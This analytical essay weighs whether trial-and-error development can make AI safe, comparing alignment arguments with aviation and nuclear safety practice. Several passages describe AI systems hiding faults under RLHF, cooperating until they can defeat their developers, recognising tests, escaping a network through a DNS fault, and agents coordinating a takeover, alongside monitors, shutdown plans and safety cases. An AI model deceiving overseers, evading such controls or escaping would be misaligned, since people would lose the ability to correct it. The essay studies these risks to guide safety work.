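John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, collected many of these arguments in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He begins with two that he expects readers to know. The first is that a sudden gain in capability would leave developers no time for repairs and perhaps no survivable failures to learn from. The second is that a system with aims of its own might behave well to avoid being corrected, so developers who looked only at its behaviour would find nothing to fix.

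Wentworth thinks both are dangerous, but he doesn't count either among the most robust reasons for trial and error to fail. He gives more weight to ordinary concealment. In his example, a software executive worried about bugs pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more later, because nobody hears about new faults.

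He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect as the executive's bonus. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they rate more highly. This removes faults the raters notice, but it also rewards anything that merely looks good to them. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that the human observer thought it had grasped it.

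The system in that experiment didn't need to be clever or to want to deceive anyone. Training favours whatever the raters overlook, so even weak systems can learn to hide faults. Wentworth fears that a company will see a problem in advance, train against it, and end up with a model that has the same problem in a less noticeable form.

He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" for this reason, which is too strong, since he also says that it probably fixes some problems. How much it fixes problems rather than hiding them depends on how good the raters are and on whether the developer has other ways to check the model. Examining the model's internals is one such check, and it is useful as long as nobody trains the model to look good on it too.

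Wentworth anticipates the objection that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. That is a fair answer, but it implies that hidden faults are fatal to humanity only if the technology is powerful enough. He therefore needs to argue about whether humanity would survive the faults, as well as whether people would see them.

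### Failures that nobody understands

Suppose someone asks a future model for a cheap fusion generator that an amateur could build in a garage. It works as promised, and she puts the plans online. She never thought to ask whether people could turn the generator into a bomb. They can, and the model would have told her if she had asked. Wentworth argues that testing can only check for problems that testers think of. AI developers' lists of dangerous abilities have the same limitation, because they can't include a danger that nobody has imagined.

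Wentworth doubts that it would be enough to ask the model which questions to ask. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. The lord sees a man running water through a heap of dung and mixing the residue with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them. He could try the recipe, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. A trustworthy adviser would solve the problem, but someone would have to align it first.

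Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of a harm that takes too long to appear. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have shown that breathing the exhaust for decades made people less intelligent and more aggressive. Those effects presumably made it harder for people to correct the mistake.

Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924 after exposure to the lead additive used in petrol. Some public-health scientists warned about exhaust fumes soon afterwards, but governments took around half a century to act. Leaded petrol is therefore better evidence that people correct mistakes too late than that they cannot see them. People did eventually correct this one, and a similar delay with AI would be fatal only if the harm were far greater or irreversible.

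The argument Wentworth considers most fundamental comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages and see which one works, but someone trying to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no such result to count. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and profit is easier to measure than benefit to customers.

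If people use powerful AI to pursue a measurable version of a goal, the measure will stop matching the goal. Police forces can lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies can raise profits by manipulating buyers. People would notice the early cases and improve the measures. In Christiano's scenario, however, the fixes eventually become too complicated for people to understand, so people hand them to AI systems that pursue measured targets of their own. Everyone may never agree at any one time that things have gone wrong.

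Wentworth thinks that working out what people want is a central part of the alignment problem and that trial and error cannot do it, whereas an engineer repairing a bridge already knows that it should stay up. One of his commenters pointed out that Christiano himself considers this danger much less severe than Wentworth does. A gradual decline also leaves years in which people could still change course, and it would take a further argument to show that they couldn't.

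### Does iteration either work or fail?

Wentworth argues that if trial and error can make AI safe, humanity will probably survive. Most futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore ones where trial and error has failed, so he thinks people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on those futures.

A commenter objected that the essay treats iteration as all or nothing. The commenter thinks iteration works by degrees, and that humanity survives if it works well enough to reach some threshold. RLHF fixes some faults and hides others, so it might still do enough good overall to reach that threshold.

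Wentworth replied that companies iterate as part of ordinary business. Customers complain, engineers record bugs and companies fix them, whether or not safety researchers take part. He argued that extra research on methods like RLHF would therefore matter only if these commercial fixes fell just short, and he thinks "we are unlikely to hit/miss by a little bit". The commenter answered that in some futures RLHF would work only because researchers had studied it in advance, and that in others its early failures would lead them to something better. Wentworth then put the probability that iteration fails to align AGI close to 1. The commenter did not think the essay could justify that much confidence.

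Extra research on iterative methods could improve humanity's prospects more than a completely different approach, even if iteration will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that commercial repairs are enough, a 10% chance that iteration works only with the extra research, and a 60% chance that it fails whatever anyone does. Most of the danger lies in the 60%. But if the extra research has a 50% chance of succeeding where it is needed, it improves humanity's prospects by five percentage points. A completely different approach with a 5% chance of working where iteration fails improves them by only three.

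So work on the hard cases doesn't necessarily do the most good just because the danger lies there. That also depends on whether anyone has a promising idea for them. Another commenter doubted that Wentworth's own preference, a precise formal account of what people want, would avoid the problem, because researchers would get that wrong at first too and have to revise it. These objections don't undermine Wentworth's list of ways trial and error can fail. But his advice depends on the middle group of futures being as small as he believes, and he supports that mainly with intuition drawn from analogies.

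A third commenter suggested that the underlying problem is irreversible catastrophe, whether or not AI improves suddenly. Iteration may eventually find a solution, if one exists, but not necessarily in the rounds available. A sudden jump might leave no rounds at all. Slower progress allows more, but the problem keeps changing as the systems become more capable. Wentworth agreed.

### The first critical try

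Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, centre their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on irreversible failure. They describe a gap between an earlier period, when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop developers from changing their goals, and a later one, when a superintelligence can do both. Developers can test their ideas only on the weaker systems, but those ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try," as Yudkowsky and Soares write in a passage quoted in Adler's review of the book.

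People often call this the "first critical try". A commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent any further attempts, so a deadline alone does not make a try critical. If astronomers spot an asteroid early enough to send two missions, the first can fail without ending the effort. But if the plan is a shield close to the Earth, nobody finds out whether it works until the asteroid arrives.

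Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. In the book's *Resources for Chapter 10*, they describe the task fairly modestly, as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky allowed that people could solve all the difficulties he described if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

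Yudkowsky illustrated the value of being able to retry with an example from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a neural network applies a mathematical function to the signal it receives. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated function that works badly in networks with many layers. Eventually they found that a far simpler function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero, works much better. Researchers could build inferior networks for decades and still try again. Yudkowsky expects the first superintelligence to depend on safety methods that are as undeveloped as neural networks were when researchers used the sigmoid.

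He and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They want an international treaty to restrict the research and monitor the most powerful chips, though Adler notes that they hope people will build superintelligence after learning how to direct it.

Having only one chance does not make failure likely, however, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try at not being poisoned, but people don't worry because poison is so improbable. Having no second try makes a mistake more serious, but other arguments are needed to show how likely a mistake is. A review in Lawfare lists three things that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen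 before the first superhuman system.

### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares support their pessimism with examples from engineering fields where mistakes are hard to undo. In May 2026, Yudkowsky described two space missions in detail in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, gathered in the pipes and exploded when the engine came back into use. NASA had learned from earlier probes, understood the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but tests on Earth could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

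Engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake. AI developers who plan to retrain or switch off a faulty system face the same danger, because some faults could make the system resist both.

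These missions are good evidence that testing and knowledge do not guarantee success, but weaker evidence that a first try is nearly hopeless. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, succeeded. A commenter also argued that more care on Earth could have prevented the fatal update, so the real mission was not the only way to discover the problem. Carlsmith's counterexample is the Moon landing, which succeeded because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

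Yudkowsky accepts that careful engineers sometimes succeed, partly because they attempt only projects that should work according to known science. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes and observations but no theory for predicting which new recipes would work. AI developers lack the kind of predictive theory that NASA had. They understand how they train a model much better than they understand what the training produces.

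As Adler points out, physicists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a nuclear reaction grows out of control, but nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes immensely dangerous. Even knowing the limit did not prevent the Chernobyl disaster, in which a reactor of a type that had run for years exploded during a safety test.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* adds that at least two people had already described, in classified reports, how a reactor of that type could explode. The authorities thought the repair was too expensive and relied on a rule in the operating manual, but the control room did not display the value operators needed to follow it. If that account is right, people understood the fault and left it in place, so the disaster is a poor example of an unforeseeable failure, and better theory alone would not have solved the problem.

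The third comparison is with computer security, where programs face attackers. A program can handle billions of ordinary requests correctly and still fail on a strange one that no customer would send by accident. Attackers look for such requests, so a long record of normal use is weak evidence that the program can withstand an attack. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI system would look for flaws in its own restraints, and it would be better at this than the people who designed them.

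Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about computer security, but their view is compatible with this one, because companies could learn from attacks they survived. The comparison with hackers therefore shows why tests might miss a flaw, but whether people could recover from the first successful attack depends on how much damage the attacker could do.

### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about it beforehand from experiments and failures. He has accused Yudkowsky of confusing the two claims. Carlsmith takes the same position as Christiano, and notes that developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from those attempts.

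Yudkowsky denies holding the stronger view. He had already written in his 2022 list that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. A defender in the comments on *Irretrievability* says that Yudkowsky has always asked whether people will learn enough. The defender compares his critics to someone who tells a struggling painter that selling paintings brings in money, when the painter already knows that and wants to find out whether the sales will cover the rent.

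This clears up a misunderstanding, but neither side has numbers to support its position. Another commenter observed that the disagreement must be about how much of what developers learn carries over to stronger systems, and that the essay doesn't establish this. Yudkowsky's historical cases show that the lessons can fall short, but they can't be used to estimate how far short they will fall for AI.

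A change of conditions doesn't always matter. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Anyone who expects trouble has to name a difference that affects how the machine works.

Yudkowsky points out that an AI system can take its own situation into account. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because a thief has reason to repay the ten if doing so might get him the billion. He can behave differently with the second loan without having become any cleverer, because the opportunity is larger. Similarly, an AI system that could not win a conflict with its developers has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so its cooperation reveals little about what it would do if it could win. Some current models already recognise tests, which is part of the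 ability they would need to behave this way.

The analogy applies only to systems that have aims of their own and plan ahead for them. A commenter on *Irretrievability* thinks the dispute depends on how likely an alignment failure is to produce such a system. A model that simply cheats on its tasks will tend to cheat while it is still weak, and its developers can study the problem. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, argues that even deceptive systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 was a failure that OpenAI could see and survive.

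Seeing clumsy deception early would be useful, but Wentworth's worry about the dashboard applies here too. If developers train a model until they no longer catch it lying, they may have made it honest or taught it to lie better. Practice on weaker systems can therefore help a lot with faults that show up early and do not depend on opportunity, but it is a much poorer guide to a system that waits to act against its developers until it can succeed.

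The same success rate with weaker systems could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how many safety methods have to keep working on more advanced ones. If safety requires all ten of a set of methods, and each has an independent 90% chance of continuing to work, all ten will work only about 35% of the time. If any one of the ten would be enough, failure is extremely unlikely. But that assumes the methods fail independently, which would not hold if a single clever opponent could defeat all of them.

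### Whether there has to be a critical try

Some people hope to make a fatal failure survivable, for instance by examining a system's internals, noticing that it has gone wrong and switching it off before it can escape. Adler replies that the plan for detecting and stopping the system would then have to work on the first try. He is a little torn, because he feels that it should be possible to make the system more robust this way. His doubt is reasonable, since an off switch may be easier to test than an AI's mind, and relying on the switch could be a considerable improvement. But the switch could still fail, just as engineers lost their ability to correct Viking 1 remotely when a faulty update cut off contact with it.

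Carlsmith goes further and asks whether AI systems need ever be in a position to defeat humanity. He calls that position a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes four versions:

- In a **unilateral** advantage, a single AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- In a **coordination** advantage, a group of agents could take over if they worked together, and they are able to do so.
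- In a **short-term correlation** advantage, people would lose control if many agents grabbed power at around the same time, even without working together.
- In a **long-term correlation** advantage, the same would happen even if the agents acted over a longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people might prevent the first by keeping power widely spread and defences strong, and that they should try. The long-term version is easier to avoid than the short-term one, since people would have months to deal with one escaped agent before the next caused trouble. A war or natural disaster could improve many agents' chances of success at once, and one agent's visible rebellion could encourage others to join.

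If people succeeded in all this, no system would ever face the choice that makes a try critical, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would lose its main premise. But people may need capable AI agents to guard against other capable agents, in cybersecurity or in war, and those guards could eventually form a group strong enough to take over. Carlsmith suggests preventing them from communicating privately, but he expects this to be difficult once they are much more intelligent than people. He thinks some group of agents will probably become able to take over if development continues unabated.

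Yudkowsky thinks plans to set one superintelligence against another would also have to work the first time. He expects such systems to reach agreements that benefit all of them and leave humans out. That is a prediction about their aims as well as their intelligence, and Carlsmith doesn't assume it. A takeover would also be risky for the AI systems. Having only one chance doesn't mean humans would lose, since both sides in a war have one chance and one of them still wins. But the risks are unequal, because people who defeated one attempt would still have to prevent the next, perhaps by a more capable system, while a successful takeover could be permanent.

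## The case for the stricter methods of aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear engineers also build machines whose worst failures nobody can undo. Before an airliner carries passengers or a reactor starts up, its maker must persuade a regulator that the chance of catastrophe is acceptably small. People who want the same requirement for frontier AI agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers should not count on surviving their mistakes, but they are more hopeful because aviation and nuclear power have worked under that condition for decades.

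*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers wrongly treat their technology as too novel for existing safety science. Alignment training, red-teaming and filters all improve a component, but whether people get hurt also depends on how that component interacts with its users, its owners and their incentives. One of the paper's examples is a program that picked American patients for extra care, using their past medical costs to measure how ill they were. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

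Kroll and colleagues dismiss talk of existential risk, which they think distracts people from harm in real systems. Their position shows that someone can want nuclear-style discipline without fearing extinction. But because they set that fear aside, their argument is little help in deciding whether the discipline would work on a system that resists correction.

Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that AI companies' safety frameworks describe no systematic method for identifying dangers. The frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but an outsider has no way to check what the experts overlooked.

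### Numerical targets

Regulators in both industries have set numerical limits for what counts as an acceptably small risk. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, a failure that would destroy a large aircraft must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

Aviation regulators derived their limit for each type of catastrophic failure, about one per billion flight hours, from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided that allowance equally among them.

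Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986, accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. The commission later adopted a working benchmark of less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima ruined five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That record is a reason not to confuse a calculated frequency with an observed one, though it isn't a fair test of the American goal, because Three Mile Island happened before the goal was set and the other reactors were outside the United States.

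Engineers have to calculate because nobody can run a reactor for 10,000 years to see what happens. They often use a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back to the part failures that could cause it. Here is a small one with made-up numbers, for an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough:

- Cooling fails when the reactor needs it, because both pumps fail **or** the power supply fails: 0.00011
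  - Both pumps fail, because pump A fails **and** pump B fails: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
  - The shared power supply fails: 0.00001

The engineer multiplies the probabilities of events joined by "and". For events joined by "or", adding the probabilities is close enough when they are small. If the reactor needs emergency cooling once every ten years, the cooling system will fail when needed about once every 90,000 years. In a full analysis, engineers add up the frequencies of many such sequences, then compare the total with the benchmark.

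The tree also shows where to spend money. A better power supply would barely change the result, whereas a third pump would make failure about ten times less likely. That estimate assumes the pumps fail independently, so it would be wrong if a single flood could reach all three. Kroll and colleagues add that the input probabilities often come from manufacturers, who assume proper maintenance. Multiplying several optimistic probabilities gives a number so small that managers may ignore it.

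Operators have run thousands of similar pumps and counted how many failed to start, but nobody has comparable failure rates for a neural network. A trained model fails because some inputs produce bad behaviour, not because it wears out as a pump does, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it receives. Those inputs change whenever people find new uses for the model, and attackers search for ones that cause failures. Engineers also can't draw a fault tree of the model's internals, because they can't identify a part that refuses dangerous requests, test it separately and assign it a failure rate.

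AI developers could try to measure the whole model's failure rate directly. Under a common statistical rule, it takes about three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion per hour. No aircraft maker could test a new design for that long, but an AI developer could, because a million copies of a model running at once would complete three billion hours in about four months. The result would still apply only to that version of the model, in conditions like those of the test. It would be weak evidence about situations that never came up, or about a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test.

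The lack of a failure rate for AI is less serious than it sounds, because aviation doesn't have one for software either. The industry's main software standard, DO-178C, instead requires a more demanding process when a fault would have worse consequences. For the most critical programs, developers trace requirements to the code that implements them and test that code thoroughly. But a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and no engineer can trace a requirement to any particular group of them.

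In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI for similar reasons. They see more promise in safety integrity levels, which specify how much a safeguard must reduce a risk. AI companies' capability thresholds already work a little like this, but each company writes its own, whereas car makers can use levels from an international standard.

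*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that deploying an AI system causes a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Even at that level, a hundred deployments with independent risks would together have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The paper recommends much lower limits for worse outcomes and points to the risk matrix used in aviation, a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Without failure data, assigning a danger to a likelihood level remains a matter of judgement.

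Risk calculations stop being useful for the most severe harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. They suggest using the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator can stop making improvements once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because hardly any cost is disproportionate to preventing extinction. The principle would either forbid the system or leave the developer to decide what is reasonable.

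Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that the companies' early frameworks did not rigorously justify their quantitative thresholds. OpenAI has since looked for something easier to measure, and suggested basing its proposed capability limits partly on perplexity, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so rival companies could compare their models on it. But it measures a model's capability, not how often the model will do harm.

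### Safety cases

If engineers can't calculate a trustworthy probability of failure, they can still explain why they believe a system is safe and let others challenge their reasoning. In a safety case, the regulator sets the goal and the operator argues that its design meets it. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in a standard notation that shows how each claim depends on others.

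Suppose an AI developer claims that a model in training cannot reach the live internet. Its evidence is an audit of the network settings and a month of exercises in which its strongest existing models tried to break out and failed. (OpenAI runs exercises like these.) To establish the claim, the developer also needs an argument that the audit covered every route out of the network, and that the models in the exercises were at least as good at escaping as the model in training will be.

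Once the developer writes that down, a reviewer can ask how anyone knows the list of routes is complete, and why the old models are a fair substitute for a new one that training should make more capable. In a case like this one, the DNS fault that let an OpenAI model out in September 2026 would undermine the claim that the audit covered every route, and a month of failed escape attempts by other models would not have made up for it.

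People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI example that cites evidence for the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" without explaining how the evidence supports it.

Clymer and colleagues describe how to build a safety case for AI in six steps. The developer describes the whole system and where it will operate, and lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. Next it divides the system into smaller parts and assesses what each could do alone. Finally it looks at what the parts could do together. They group the arguments a developer could use into four types:

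| Argument | What the developer must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Testers may miss methods that users or the model would find |
| Control | The model could not cause one with the present safeguards in place | Testers may miss ways around the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will not | Rare inputs and new conditions may bring out behaviour that testers never saw |
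| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe | Someone must first show that the advisers deserve trust |

An inability argument is the most like an ordinary engineering test. Testers work out how the model might cause a catastrophe and design easier tasks that it would have to master first. They train the model on those tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it couldn't cause the catastrophe. But a developer can no longer make this argument just as the model becomes dangerous. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn to arguments further down the table as AI systems become more capable, and those will probably need fundamental research before anyone can rely on them. They rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

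Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety in other industries, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. They mainly criticize the AI versions for concentrating on the moment of deployment. A jet engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and the tests confirm this. An AI developer that only tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has skipped most of the safety case. It ought to explain, for instance, what it left out of the training data and why it chose an architecture whose reasoning people can read.

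Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that independent experts should write a "risk case" against each system, so that reviewers hear both sides. They say that the British defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This usefully corrects the history, but it is a weak reason not to try the idea, since people who write a case for their own system tend to overlook its faults.

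A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Haddon-Cave then suggested calling the document a risk case, so that the people writing it would look for dangers. Some AI researchers worry that developers might treat safety cases the same way, and would rather they simply gathered evidence. Some doubt that companies will produce strong safety cases at all.

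OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026, a week after the DNS incident. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as the eventual goal. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well.)

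The guidelines are stricter than that wording suggests. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague outside the team writing the case for a training run must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. The dissenting report is close to the risk case that Clymer and colleagues wanted.

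As The Indian Express noted, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. Feakins and colleagues had complained of the opposite gap, so a full safety case would have to cover both training and deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. By mid-November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. This meant that it had either moved very quickly in seven weeks or was using the term more loosely than nuclear engineers do.

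A nuclear operator can't start a reactor if its safety case doesn't satisfy the regulator. The largest difference at OpenAI is that the reviewers with a veto all work for the company, though its safety committee and auditors get access to the case. If an outside regulator applied the nuclear rule strictly, frontier training might have to stop, since OpenAI admits that safety cases of nuclear quality are difficult to write for AI. Advocates of the stricter methods would then have to accept a lower standard or join the people calling for a halt.

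### Looking for hazards in the whole system

A safety case is only as good as its list of dangers. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for making that list. She thinks engineers focus too much on broken parts, because accidents also happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. She treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines give commands, receive feedback and sometimes act on an incorrect model of what is happening.

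Mylius tried the method on a published scenario in which an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness write code and run experiments. The analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Mylius chose the loss of secret code, which could happen if the agent sent it outside the company. This gives a rule that the agent must not send out sensitive data.
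2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, with arrows for commands and feedback. His diagram included the people using the agent, the programs monitoring it, a human auditor and the team responsible for the safeguards.
3. They take each command and look for ways it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
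4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, and use the answers to design safeguards.

One of the commands in the diagram is the safety team's order to shut the agent down. The team might never give the order, give it when nothing is wrong, or give it too late. Mylius followed up the last possibility. In his scenario, the team notices an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. The staff persuade themselves that extra monitoring will be enough. The security people disagree but lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the code gets out.

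No component fails in this story, since the alarm and the off switch both work. A fault tree built from component failures could easily miss it, and so could a test of the model. The fix is organisational, and OpenAI's later rules include two versions: a veto for the head of safety, and a pause that takes effect without anyone's permission.

Mylius concluded that the method can reveal causes that an unstructured discussion may miss, and recommended that companies try it alongside their existing tests. He cited a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start.

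His own study is weaker evidence. He analysed a written scenario rather than a working system, and the safety-case sketch he compared it with was never presented as complete. He doesn't claim that only STPA would have found these causes. He also took his list of hazards from existing work on threats, so the analysis was more likely to reveal new routes to known dangers than new dangers. STPA would still miss the danger in Wentworth's fusion generator if nobody had thought to list bombs among the losses.

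STPA doesn't give a probability either, which Mylius defends by arguing that there is little data to base one on. A more serious difficulty with AI is that the method can't examine a command or channel that is missing from the analyst's diagram. An analyst can draw every pipe in a chemical plant, but a capable agent might influence a person or another program through a channel the analyst never drew.

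### Normal accidents and high reliability

Even if a developer did all of this well, it might not be enough. Safety researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether even an excellent organisation can run certain technologies without eventually having a disaster.

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought it could not. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe it had closed. They misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was unremarkable on its own.

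Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complexity he meant that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that events follow each other too fast for people to step in. Extra safeguards may not help much, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow's remedy was to simplify such systems and loosen their connections. Where that was impossible and the potential disaster was bad enough, he wanted society to give up the technology, and he put nuclear power in that category.

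Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied why some dangerous organisations rarely had accidents. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets about a minute apart on a crowded deck. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, investigate small mistakes as if they were large ones, and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank, so that even a junior sailor on a carrier can stop a landing.

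In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared high reliability theory with Perrow's theory, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a string of close calls, some caused by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide. Luck had played a large part in the absence of accidental nuclear detonations, which had seemed to support high reliability theory.

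A company might use hundreds of AI agents to write software, test it and install it on the machines that other agents use. A bad change could spread through the whole system before anyone had read it. According to Perrow's theory, the company will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are, and adding more monitoring agents could make the system harder to understand. The company should put delays between the agents, keep groups of them apart and limit what each group can affect.

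High-reliability theory allows for a better outcome, but only under demanding conditions. The sailor who stops a landing can see the deck and has a few seconds to act, while a person supervising agents that exchange thousands of messages a minute has neither advantage. Carrier crews also refined their routines over decades, on equipment that changed slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. To get the benefits of a high-reliability organisation, the company would have to slow the agents down at the points where people make decisions, or use automatic stops.

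The two theories therefore lead to much the same first step, loosening the links. They differ on whether the company could then continue safely for years. A year without an accident wouldn't show which is right, because neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen.

Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow but reject the idea that disasters are unforeseeable accidents of complexity. They argue that in many famous cases, people knew about the danger and the organisation failed to act. For example, some people working on the space shuttle Challenger knew that cold weather put its rubber seals at risk. If most disasters are like that, better organisations could prevent many of them, and Perrow was too pessimistic. It would also mean that Mylius's scenario, in which security staff can see the problem but can't stop the work, is a more typical danger for AI than an interaction nobody could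 have imagined.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had passed the certification process that AI reformers admire before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots struggled to bring it up.

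Under the rules, a single faulty sensor should not be able to destroy an airliner. But Boeing had not classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail much further without properly redoing the analysis. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

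Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for Boeing's neglect of safety work on the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system's good performance on a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence. The version on the MAX differed in important ways, and the company did not explain the differences to pilots.

So the one-in-a-billion target gave no protection once someone had put the failure in the wrong category. AI developers could easily make the same mistakes. A company that cites an earlier model's good behaviour as evidence that a more capable successor will behave well is repeating Boeing's argument about the tanker. A company that expects an employee to notice an alarm and stop an agent in time is making Boeing's assumption about pilots, and may have tested it no better than Boeing did.

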